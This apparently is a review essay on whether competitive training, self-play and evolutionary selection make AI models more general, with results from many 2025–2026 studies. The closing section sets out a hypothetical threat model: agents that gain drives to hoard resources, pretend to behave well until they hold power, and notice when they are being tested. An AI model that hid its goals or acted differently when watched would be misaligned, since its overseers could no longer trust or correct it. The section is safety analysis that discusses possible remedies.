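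The generated code could determine which moves were legal and who had won, but fixed code assigned the rewards and concealed hidden cards. A second language model then wrote its own version of each game from the same description. If the two versions produced different results from the same moves, the researchers rejected the game. They accepted 26 of 80 proposed games, which gave them 29 families including the original three. Changes to the rules, board sizes and notation expanded these into 336 variants.

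Qwen3-32B first played the games against itself, and a smaller model learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then trained by playing against itself.

The researchers built several alternatives to the first stage, using the same teacher and amount of text. One used only SPIRAL's three games. Another used logic puzzles, object-tracking tasks and competition mathematics, none of which has an opponent. The table gives the average score on 13 benchmarks. The middle three columns are separate alternatives, and the last column continues from the one before it.

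| Model | Before | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's games | Generated games | Generated games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Training Qwen3-4B-Base on the non-game problems and on SPIRAL's three competitive games gave scores within 0.2 points of each other. Training it on the wider range of generated games gave a higher score than either. But Mistral-Nemo scored 5.8 points higher after training on the non-game problems than on the generated games, and SPIRAL's games slightly lowered its score. Games with an opponent therefore have no consistent advantage for training.

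Most of the improvement also came before the smaller model had played any games. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points in total, 17.0 from imitation and 2.4 from self-play. The imitation stage is fixed-task training, since the records did not change in response to the learner. It worked only when the records included the teacher's reasoning. A model trained to imitate the moves alone fell to 28.8, far below its starting point.

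The non-game problems, where the teacher had no opponent, produced nearly as good results on Qwen3-4B-Base as the games did. The game records did come from the teacher competing with itself, which could be cited as evidence that competition is essential, but the teacher was not learning as it played, so its opponent never got stronger.

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) separates learning from competition even more clearly. Small networks become expert at board games by competing against themselves and searching ahead. A program turns the records of these searches into written explanations of why one move is better than another, and a language model learns from the explanations. The language model never takes part in the games, but its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6.

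### Variety among games

Li and colleagues found that a wider range of games helped Qwen3-4B-Base more than a larger number of examples. When they increased the number of game families but kept the number of recorded games the same, the model's average score rose from 59.1 with four families to 63.5 with 23, and the largest gain was between four and eight. With all 29 families, about 1,000 recorded games were enough to reach 62.3, and adding more made little difference.

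All these games were zero-sum, so variety mattered even when the degree of rivalry stayed the same. The gain extended beyond skills that the games obviously practise. With the generated games, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 6.1 points higher in mathematics than with SPIRAL's games, its largest gain, but slightly lower in logic and tracking. The researchers explain that many of the new betting and trading games need arithmetic to score a hand or a stock of goods, while SPIRAL's three games did not. If they are right, the extra benefit came from what the games were about, and the same arithmetic could presumably appear in a task without an opponent.

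A larger collection creates a problem for the second stage, because the model seldom plays any one variant and a running average for each has little to go on. Li and colleagues therefore combine two estimates of the expected result:

b = (K · ȳ + κ · m) / (K + κ).

ȳ is the average result of the K other recent plays of the same game from the same seat. m is a prediction based on the game's rules and size, which the algorithm learns from the whole collection. The constant κ, which they set to 4, determines how much weight the prediction gets. If four other plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. The full method also subtracts an estimate of how good the player's position was at each move.

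With SPIRAL's older baseline, self-play on the generated games added only 0.2 points to Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 2.4 for the new method. The same baseline added 1.9 points when the model trained on SPIRAL's own three games. The 8B model instead gained more from the generated games (1.7 points) than from the three (0.4 points). More variety reliably helped models that imitated a teacher, but whether it helped during self-play depended on the algorithm and the model.

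### Rewarding the reasoning that carries over

Winning a game does not require reasoning that is useful elsewhere. A poker player can win with the rule that a king beats a queen, which is no help with algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore change SPIRAL's training signal to

A′ = A · φ + 0.2 · ψ.

A is the ordinary advantage from the game. GPT-4 scores the model's reasoning from 0 to 1 (φ) for how far it relies on general methods, such as listing cases or calculating expected values, and from −1 to 1 (ψ) for whether it deepens, adapts and stays consistent over the game. A win through purely game-specific reasoning has φ = 0, so the result of the game contributes nothing to learning.

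The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on SPIRAL's three games with both methods. Stratagem scored higher on eight of nine benchmarks, including 76.0 against 71.0 on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. It scored 20% against 10% on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition with only 30 questions, so the difference is three correct answers. The two methods differed by half a point on programming.

When the researchers removed ψ, the AIME score fell to 13.3% and most other scores changed by less than two points. They did not remove φ alone, although φ is meant to select reasoning that transfers. The method also relies on scores from GPT-4, a much stronger model. Stratagem is therefore evidence that feedback on reasoning can improve transfer, but its extra gain over SPIRAL comes from GPT-4's feedback, not from more competition.

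Feng and colleagues also trained on each game separately. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average score across the nine benchmarks from 36.9 to 45.9, compared with 47.2 for all three games. As in SPIRAL, training on this one tiny game produced almost nine tenths of the gain from training on all three.

### Models that set their own problems

In another family of methods, a proposer (or "challenger") writes problems and a solver answers them. Absolute Zero and R-Zero are two well-known examples. In Absolute Zero, one model does both jobs. It sets itself coding tasks, and a computer checks its answers by running the code. R-Zero starts with two copies of the same model and trains them separately. It has no outside checker, so the solver answers each question several times and the most common answer counts as correct.

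Whether the proposer and solver are rivals depends on how the proposer is rewarded. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a third model scores the solver's answers from 0 to 1. If the average score on a task is r, the challenger, which proposes the tasks, earns 1 − r, minus a penalty for repeating itself. This is close to a contest, because the challenger loses what the solver gains. Chu and colleagues call it "adversarial but not strictly zero-sum". Even so, they train the solver only on the tasks where the quality of its answers varies most, which excludes tasks it always fails.

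*WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the challenger most when the solver gets a question right half the time. If the solver improves from 10% to 50%, both roles earn more. Their rewards conflict only above 50%. A challenger with this reward behaves more like a tutor than an opponent, even though the researchers call the method self-play. The aim, as in environment design, is to find tasks at the edge of the learner's ability.

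WIST's challenger also reads a web page before writing a question, which the solver must answer without seeing the page. Its developers compared it with R-Zero, which uses no outside material, and with SPICE, which takes documents from a curated collection. Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 33.3 to 40.6 with R-Zero, 41.8 with SPICE and 43.1 with WIST. Training on problems drawn from its own knowledge evidently improved the model a good deal, and outside material added a little more.

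### Problems that grow with the solver

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, extend this idea from single questions to whole environments. One model acts as both designer and agent. As designer, it writes a small interactive world as a computer program, together with a hint that doesn't give away the answer. As agent, it attempts the task with and without the hint. The designer's reward depends partly on the difference between the two average scores, which estimates regret. On one task, the agent averaged 0.30 alone and 0.65 with the hint, so the estimate was 0.35. As in earlier regret-based methods, the designer gets no reward for tasks that are impossible or already mastered. The difference makes up 40% of the reward, and the rest is given for tasks that the agent wins between 40% and 60% of the time.

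PAIRED, an earlier method of environment design, used a second student to show that a level was solvable. SPADE gets the same information from the agent's own attempts with a hint, so it has no second learner that benefits from beating the first.

The researchers trained a model with 30 billion parameters in worlds based on games and puzzles, most of which have no opponent. They changed parts of the method and compared average scores on eight benchmarks.

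| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Designer rewarded by a simpler signal, without hints | 55.9 |
| Two kinds of skill instead of six | 53.7 |
| No outside documents for the designer | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier tasks | 53.2 |
| Fixed set of tasks written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| 400 environments built by people | 53.0 |
| Designer neither trained nor given a memory | 40.5 |

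Reducing the six kinds of skill to two removed more than half of the gain. This agrees with the result for game families. Li and colleagues cite several other studies in which adding environments improved a language model's generalisation more reliably than training longer on a fixed set.

The last row shows that variety is not enough by itself. The designer in that row still drew on outside documents, and its tasks were as diverse as those of the full method by the researchers' measure, yet the agent scored almost ten points lower than before training. A designer without documents made tasks with too little variety, at one point producing the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. The tasks apparently have to be both varied and suited to the learner. But these comparisons change several things at once, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The weakest version lacked both a trained designer and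 a memory, and the GPT-5.5 tasks differed from SPADE's in who wrote them as well as in being fixed.

SPADE improved performance somewhat on distant subjects, but much more on new puzzles that resembled the training. Scores rose by 5.8 to 18.3 points on four sets of generated puzzles, 5.4 on a science test, 4.1 on a programming test and about one on competition mathematics.

### The limits of marking one's own work

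A model that generates its own training may eventually run out of new things to learn from it. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can improve when it also has to mark its own answers. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Ann were a knave, Bob would be a knight, but then his statement would be false. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave.

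The researchers gave the model puzzles without solutions. It wrote several answers to each and then judged every answer repeatedly. The algorithm treated answers the model consistently judged right as good examples and those it consistently judged wrong as bad ones, and made the good ones more likely. More elaborate versions let the model revise its answers, repeated the process or moved from easy puzzles to hard ones.

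| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round of self-marking | 40.7% |
| Revision after its own feedback | 42.2% |
| Repeated rounds | 44.1% |
| Easy puzzles first | 44.8% |
| One round marked with the true answers | 46.6% |
| Best training with true answers | 53.3% |

The model could learn from its own judgement, but even the best version fell short of a single round with the true answers. Results also depended on model size. A model with 1 billion parameters hardly improved, while one with 12 billion reached 52.8%, almost matching its 53.6% with true answers. A larger model can apparently detect more of its own mistakes.

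The puzzles in this experiment were fixed and neither role gained when the other did badly, so it does not test rivalry. It does help explain why games are useful for training. In SPIRAL, the game's program determines the result, so the model gets information from outside itself and cannot wrongly decide that it has won. A proof checker or a set of known answers also provides such information, so this advantage comes from verifiable rewards in general, not from competition.

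J-Zero is meant to avoid the limit by improving the judge along with the other two models. It uses pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. For example, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task should usually beat one written in a single attempt. Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the methods they compared it with got worse after two. However, J-Zero's judge started as a model already trained to rate answers.

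The position paper *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to training algorithms and too little to the data that self-play generates. As a model improves, its proposer tends to keep writing problems from areas the model has already mastered. The solver gets them right and seems to be doing well, but learns little. Problems that were once hard also become less useful. The paper recommends tracking how uncertain the model still is about each kind of task, dropping what it has mastered and moving to less explored subjects.

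On this view, self-play helps only while its tasks contain something the model can still learn. Yu and colleagues support this with two mathematics models whose scores rose over three rounds of training on answers they had labelled themselves, from 37.1 to 40.3 and from 45.3 to 50.6. After that, the models gained little or got worse. Neither model was playing an opponent, so the result shows that self-generated data can stop helping, but not how soon this would happen in a game. Yu and colleagues also find that a proposer writes a much wider range of tasks when it starts from a varied set of examples, which fits SPADE's results with outside documents.

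### The missing comparisons

Scores from these studies are hard to compare, because even the starting point varies. Four of the training runs used the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on MATH-500, as did Feng and colleagues' own run of SPIRAL:

| Training run | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | 73.4 | 78.2 |
| SPIRAL, run by Feng and colleagues | 65.8 | 71.0 |
| Stratagem | 65.8 | 76.0 |
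| R-Zero, run for the WIST comparison | 57.0 | 77.0 |
| WIST | 57.0 | 78.2 |

Before this training, the same model scored from 57.0 to 73.4 depending on how the researchers prompted it and marked its answers, a wider range than most of the gains they report. Four of the five runs still ended within about two points of each other, though two involved beating an opponent and two involved answering questions. A plausible explanation is that the model could already solve most of these problems after pretraining, and that several kinds of practice taught it to do so reliably.

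To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need to train two copies of a model by reinforcement learning for the same length of time, one against itself and the other on solitary problems of matching difficulty. None of these studies did this. Li and colleagues came closest, but they used their non-game problems only for imitation. Because those problems have known answers, they could also have used them for a second stage of training, by reinforcement learning. Self-play added 2.4 points, but any further reinforcement learning might have added just as much.

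A stricter test would keep the game but remove the competing model. A model could practise Kuhn poker against a fixed program that plays the equilibrium strategy, or receive positions from the game and earn a reward for calculating the best move. It could also play a version of the trading game in which both players share the profit. If all of these improved the model's mathematics as much as self-play does, the benefit would come from the reasoning the game requires. Liu and colleagues cite one result consistent with this: in a system called ViGaL, a model that played visual games alone also got better at mathematics.

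Such tests should include models that have already had thorough post-training, since SPIRAL's gains shrank to a point or two on those. Researchers would also have to repeat each run several times. The results for SPIRAL's games and the non-game problems differed by 0.2 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, which is too little to tell which is better from a single run of each.

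## Selecting among populations of models and programs

In most of the language-model experiments, one network played both sides, so no model replaced another. Evolutionary methods do select some variants over others. They make altered copies of a model or program, score them, then alter the better ones again. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies one of these methods to mathematics, describes the loop as a generator that introduces variation and an evaluator that measures fitness.

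When variants score by beating one another, each improvement gives the others a new problem. On a fixed test, a rival can displace a variant but cannot make its task harder. Leibo and colleagues' argument therefore applies only to contests between variants.

### Population-based training

Jaderberg and colleagues point out that population-based training, in which lagging models copy better ones, finds a schedule of settings, whereas most tuning looks for one fixed set. For example, large learning steps may work best early in training and small ones later, so a developer who has to choose a single size must compromise. In a population, models with large steps can lead at first and models with small steps can overtake them later, so the final model results from a schedule that nobody had to design.

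The method has also trained image generators, and *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that trained a network to synthesise human speech. In these uses, each model still learns by ordinary training, and selection mainly adjusts how it learns. The models are ranked against one another, but one model's success does not make the task harder for the others. The capture-the-flag agents were an exception, because they earned their scores by playing against one another.

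### Programs that fight earlier winners

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested programs by having them compete in Core War, a programming game from 1984. In the game, small programs called warriors share a computer memory of 8,000 cells, and a warrior wins by crashing the others and being the last one running. Warriors can overwrite any cell, so a common tactic is to scatter instructions that stop any program that executes them.

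GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, writes the warriors and proposes changes to them. In the first round, a warrior is evolved to beat a given opponent. In each later round, a new one is evolved to beat that opponent and the previous winners in a single battle. If N warriors fight for T steps, those still running share N/T points at every step. When two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5.

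The opponents stay the same during a round, and the score only ranks the candidates. The winner then joins the opponents, which changes the task for the next round. These changes get smaller over time because the newest winner is one of two opponents in the second round but one of ten in the tenth.

The researchers first ran single rounds, evolving a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of these opponents. Individually, they beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average, because each had adapted to the one opponent it trained against.

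Kumar and colleagues then ran 96 longer evolutions and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors, without letting the winners adapt to them. The average share that the winners beat or tied with rose over the rounds, even when each round used only the latest winner as the opponent. One warrior, which the researchers picked as an example, beat 80% of the human-written ones. Using up to ten past winners as opponents, instead of just the latest, cut rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

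This is good evidence that evolving a program against changing opponents can prepare it for opponents it hasn't faced. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry, because a run of many rounds involves both a longer search and more opponents than a single round. A fairer control would use the same amount of search to evolve a warrior against a large, fixed set of varied opponents.

Keeping the warriors diverse also helped. Within each round, the algorithm uses a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts warriors into a grid by how much memory they touch and how many parallel processes they start. A newcomer competes only with the current holder of its cell. The search did worse when all the warriors shared one cell, especially in later rounds.

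Winners from separate runs of the contest became more alike in how they performed against the human-written warriors, although their code remained different. The trend was weak, but it suggests that the arms race was pushing warriors towards one good all-round strategy for Core War.

### Competition for a limited supply of points

Models can also affect each other's scores without facing each other directly. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), models compete for points as animals compete for food. The method makes a new model by merging two existing ones. It splits their parameter lists at a random place, mixes the first parts in one ratio and the second parts in the reverse ratio, and keeps the result if it outperforms the worst model in the archive.

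Model i's fitness is

f(i) = Σⱼ cⱼ · s(i, j) / (zⱼ^α + ε), summed over the questions j.

Here s(i, j) is the model's score on question j, zⱼ is the population's total score on that question, and cⱼ is the number of points available. ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With α = 1, the models that answer a question share its points, so a model does well by answering questions that others cannot. If ten models answer a one-point question, each gets a tenth of a point, but if only one model answers it, that model gets the full point.

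The questions stay the same, but rivals change the value of each answer. Crowding had a similar effect on Leibo and colleagues' Malthusian islands, where learners gained by finding food others had missed.

Abrantes and colleagues tested the effect of competition by lowering α, which weakens it, while evolving small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Results were better early on, but the population settled sooner on worse networks. They also merged two language models, one specialised in mathematics and the other in shopping on a simulated website. All the merging methods had the same number of evaluations, and the scores are averages of three runs.

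| Model | Mathematics | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Merged with competition for points | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| Merged by a genetic algorithm without it | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| Merged with MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |

The full method also pairs models with complementary strengths, but removing this step lowered the average by only 0.5 points, so competition for points probably explains much of the 3.4-point lead over the genetic algorithm. MAP-Elites preserved more variety than the genetic algorithm but did no better. Some of that variety was useless because MAP-Elites reserves places for models that do badly.

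The merged model is broader than either specialist, but it lost almost half of the mathematics score and has no skill that both parents lacked. Merging did preserve an ability that selection had not tested. An image generator evolved only on Japanese captions still worked with English ones, which most of its parents had been trained on.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, uses fixed tests. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries changes and measures the results.

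The method starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. In each step, an agent edits its own code to make a new version, which attempts a set of programming problems. The language model's parameters never change. Every version that can still edit code is kept permanently in an archive, so agents compete to reproduce but don't have to compete to survive.

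An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is the share of problems it solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solved 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solved 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is more likely to be chosen.

Zhang and colleagues compared several versions after 80 steps. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages.

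| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Always modifying the latest agent removes both selection by score and the diversity of the archive. It brought almost no progress because one bad change harms every later version. Modifying the best agent instead restores selection, which added about 16 points on each benchmark. Allowing weaker agents to be chosen too added another 8 to 10 points. At two points in the SWE-bench run, an ancestor of the eventual best agent scored below its parent, and a search that always modified the best agent so far could have abandoned that lineage.

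The improvements partly transferred. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 28.9%, and the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%. The SWE-bench agent's code also raised the score of a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the Polyglot agent's code raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. All of this transfer was within programming, and it came from better tools and working methods, such as editing single lines or making several attempts and choosing the best.

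No agent made the problems harder for another. Zhang and colleagues regard the single fixed objective as a constraint and suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents. Later systems have mostly changed other parts of the loop. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the productivity of all of an agent's descendants to guide selection. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and have improved in more than one domain.

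### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that applies selection to programs for solving a problem the user has chosen. The user supplies a function that scores any proposed program. Language models receive some of the earlier programs with their scores and suggest changes. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

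The researchers compared AlphaEvolve with a version that repeatedly gave the language models the same initial program. This version did significantly worse on both problems they tried. But it removed the chance to build on earlier work as well as selection, so the result doesn't show how much comparing variants contributed. The researchers also didn't separately remove AlphaEvolve's method for maintaining diversity, which is based partly on MAP-Elites.

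Competition among programs in AlphaEvolve mostly serves to rank answers, but in many of the mathematical problems it also changes where later programs start. Each new search program receives the best solution its predecessors found and has to improve on it within a time limit. Early programs made large gains from crude solutions, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments. The task therefore changed as the population improved, although this was closer to cooperation than to direct competition, because each program benefited from its predecessors' success.

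Some of the resulting programs handle cases they did not evolve on, though each still solves only its own problem. AlphaEvolve used records of past workloads to write a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which beat the existing rule on recent workloads that were not in those records. In use, it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has since improved a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing.

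### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Selection and teamwork are easy to confuse because both involve many copies of a model. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can start at rest and, under a smooth outside force, reach unlimited speed in finite time. The proof settled one of the Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 agents running at once found it some 88 hours after the first agents started.

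OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the agents mainly as collaborators. They worked in groups and could message others in their own group. Staff asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to disprove it, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, staff used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The group that found the solution had received ideas in this way.

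OpenAI's staff did select among lines of work. Nearly 100 agents had spent about 50 hours solving a related problem, the Euler equations without viscosity or an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI does not report that agents earned points by beating one another, or that it replaced weak agents with copies of strong ones. As disclosed, then, the agents divided the work and shared results, and people decided where to put the effort.

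Competition can also be combined with sharing. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) presents EinsteinArena, a website where agents compete on a leaderboard for each open problem. The agents can read the best solutions submitted so far and discuss failed attempts, so a leading agent helps its rivals catch up.

### What more agents add

OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes run in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The software developer Simon Willison calculates that all 300 billion would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

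The run shows that a very large team of agents can solve an extremely hard problem, but it is unclear how much the number of agents mattered. OpenAI did not report a run with 100 or 1,000 agents on the same problem, so the contribution of the last 9,000 is unknown. OpenAI also switched to a further trained version of its model during the effort, and the agents had the Euler result to build on.

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, surveys experiments that varied the number of agents. He concludes that adding agents speeds up work, because they can work on many problems at once, but that gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop. He also cites figures from OpenAI's own research, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. These figures measure activity, not the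 difficulty of the problems solved. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like and that better ways of dividing problems could change his conclusions.

A simple calculation, not taken from Naam, shows how returns can diminish as agents are added. If each agent independently has a chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of n agents solves it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10%, ten agents have a 65% chance and a hundred are almost certain to succeed, so another thousand add almost nothing. With p = 0.01%, a hundred agents have only a 1% chance, but 10,000 have a 63% chance. Large numbers can therefore help a great deal on a hard problem. But copies of one model tend to miss the same ideas, and if the problem needs an idea that none of them would ever have, p is zero and no number of independent attempts will help. Sharing partial results can raise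 p, which may be why OpenAI passed ideas between groups.

There are also limits to how far people can divide research among themselves. The research group Epoch AI argues in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that forecasts of automated research need to consider both how much effort becomes available and how quickly we get better at using large amounts of it at once. The group still expects automation to speed up technology enormously.

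### A better group and a better model

A population of models or programs can solve more problems without any of its members learning to generalise. In Digital Red Queen and AlphaEvolve, selection changed the programs that a language model wrote but left the model unchanged. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the code around its model. OpenAI's agents produced a proof, but the company doesn't report training its model on their work.

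Population-based training and merging change a model's parameters. To test whether such a model generalises better, researchers can take it out of the population and give it unfamiliar tasks alone, as Leibo and colleagues did when they placed single clams on empty islands. Developers could also improve a single model by training it on a record of a group's discoveries, without that model having to compete.

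## Whether competitive pressure makes AI systems dangerous

Training models to compete with each other could make them more general but still be a bad idea if it also gave them goals that nobody wanted. Ngo considers competition a plausible route to AGI, and therefore worries about what else agents would learn from it.

### How rivalry could shape an agent's goals

Ngo expects developers to choose a reward that matters little in itself and rely on competition to produce the skills they want, because those skills are hard to recognise and reward directly. Suppose developers put a group of agents in a simulated world and reward each one for the food it gathers, though they have no use for the food. To get more food than the others, the agents might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions, which are the skills the developers want.

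The agents' goals are hard to control. Most of what they learn comes from dealing with one another, so changing the reward from food to water would make little difference. Developers could add a penalty for bad behaviour, but it is unclear what counts as bad in a world where every task is only an exercise and hoarding simulated food, for example, harms nobody.

Ngo expects gathering resources and building coalitions to be useful in almost every situation that arises among rivals. If training rewards an agent for these behaviours over a very long period, they may become core motivations that the agent pursues for their own sake.

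The developers then train the agent briefly for a real job, such as running a company, and penalise it for taking resources for itself. The agent might lose its desire for resources, or it might realise that it will get more of them by behaving well until it has more power. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely, because it takes only one extra inference, while the first requires removing a goal that training had strengthened all along. In both cases, the agent would appear to the developers to be doing the job well.

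The last step assumes that an agent can tell when people are judging it. This was speculative in 2020 but now has some support. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. This makes it more plausible that a model could hide a drive to amass resources, but does not show that any model is doing so.

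Oliver Sourbut, a machine-learning researcher who built on Ngo's work, distinguishes reflex-like motivations from goals that an agent plans to achieve. He worries mainly about these goals, because an agent can find new ways to pursue them in situations it never met in training. He expects simple drives towards survival and acquisition to form early when agents compete for resources. An animal with no drive to survive would leave few descendants, even if it could predict exactly how a predator would kill it.

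Sourbut is less sure that early drives are hard to remove. Later skills may build on them and spread them through the network, which would make them difficult to train away. Further training might instead compress them into something simple that researchers could find and edit. He leans towards the first possibility but would like to see it tested.

Ngo also describes a kind of competition that seems harmless. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real photographs. Each has to improve because the other does, but neither is rewarded for surviving or multiplying, so nothing pushes them towards self-interest. AlphaZero's self-play is similar, since a Go program has no resources to keep after the game. The danger Ngo describes therefore seems to come much more from long contests over resources that are useful for almost everything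 than from competition itself. Ngo adds that a complex environment could have the same effect as rivals. A lone agent in a world with hard winters, for example, might also learn to hoard.

### Rewarding obedience

Ngo's first remedy is to teach obedience while an agent's motivations are still forming. People, or characters representing them, would give instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often go against what the agent already wants, so that it can reliably get rewards only by obeying. Some might be orders that people would never want carried out in reality, because an agent could not follow those just by guessing what people like.

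Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that an agent that already wants to survive and gather resources could learn to obey as a means to both. It would then pass every test of obedience but stop obeying once obedience no longer helped. This objection to Ngo's remedy uses the same reasoning as Ngo's own argument about the chief executive.

Ngo answered that training an agent to be obedient differs in timing and content from training it for a job. Job training comes at the very end, when the agent's goals have had more than 99% of its training to settle, whereas obedience training might start after 20%. Instructions can also directly oppose an agent's existing motivations, which is much harder to arrange in a job such as running a company. He agreed that Hubinger's concern remained.

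Testing whether an agent will act against a suspected motivation helps, but it does not always reveal the motivation. An agent that cares only about resources will still obey an order to give away its food if the reward for obeying is worth more than the food. To distinguish it from an agent that cares about obeying, developers would need situations where disobeying gains the agent more resources and it believes that nobody will find out.

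Another reader pointed out that a program that automatically scores agents on obedience can teach them the wrong lesson. If it tells agents to jump and rewards those that stay off the ground longest, they may learn to leap off cliffs. Agents could also exploit their rivals' obedience. In a population that obeys a voice from the sky, an agent can benefit by climbing a tree and shouting for food, and the others will then learn to distrust any instruction in an unfamiliar form.

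Sourbut doubts that developers could cancel out unwanted motivations by balancing each instruction with its opposite. Agents told to build towers and agents told to take them down would both benefit from levers, pulleys and teammates, so the drive to acquire such advantages would remain.

### Moving to safer training

Ngo's second remedy accepts the dangerous training but ends it early. He ranks four kinds of training from the safest to the most dangerous:

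1. training a language model to answer questions correctly
2. reinforcement learning on a range of limited tasks, such as games
3. reinforcement learning on general tasks in large simulated worlds, over long periods
4. reinforcement learning in worlds where agents compete.

He expects the safer kinds to make AGI harder to reach. But he suspects the difficulty lies mainly in getting started, so developers could begin with competition and move an agent up the list as it becomes more capable.

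Ngo gives three reasons for thinking that progress would continue. Developers can make questions and limited tasks almost as hard as they like. A capable agent explores better, so it can learn even when rewards are rare. An agent that has acted in a world can also connect words to things in it. Ngo compares this with Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind before she was two and still earned a degree from Harvard in four years. In his view, evolution had already prepared her brain to learn from very little information. He calls this example speculative.

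The plan also requires the agent to lose its dangerous motivations, and Ngo is very uncertain that it would. He suggests finding the part of the network responsible for pursuing goals and removing it before the safer training begins. That would take less detailed knowledge than reading an agent's thoughts, but it works only if the goals are separate from the rest of the network. If Sourbut is right that early motivations may spread through the network, removing them could also damage the skills competition was meant to produce.

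Some readers doubted the ranking. One argued that a system that answers questions well is not clearly safe, because giving good directions requires some route planning, and writing a good advertising slogan requires a model of human psychology and a way to aim at profit. Ngo replied that he still found it quite plausible that a system could be much more intelligent than people but much less inclined to pursue its own goals.

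Language-model developers have since done roughly the opposite, as Ngo already noticed in 2020, by applying reinforcement learning after pretraining. Their models acquire broad skills before they practise pursuing goals over long periods, so Ngo's concern about drives formed during prolonged early training among rivals does not fit them well. But the kind of training he considers riskier then comes last, with no safer stage afterwards to correct what the models learn from it.

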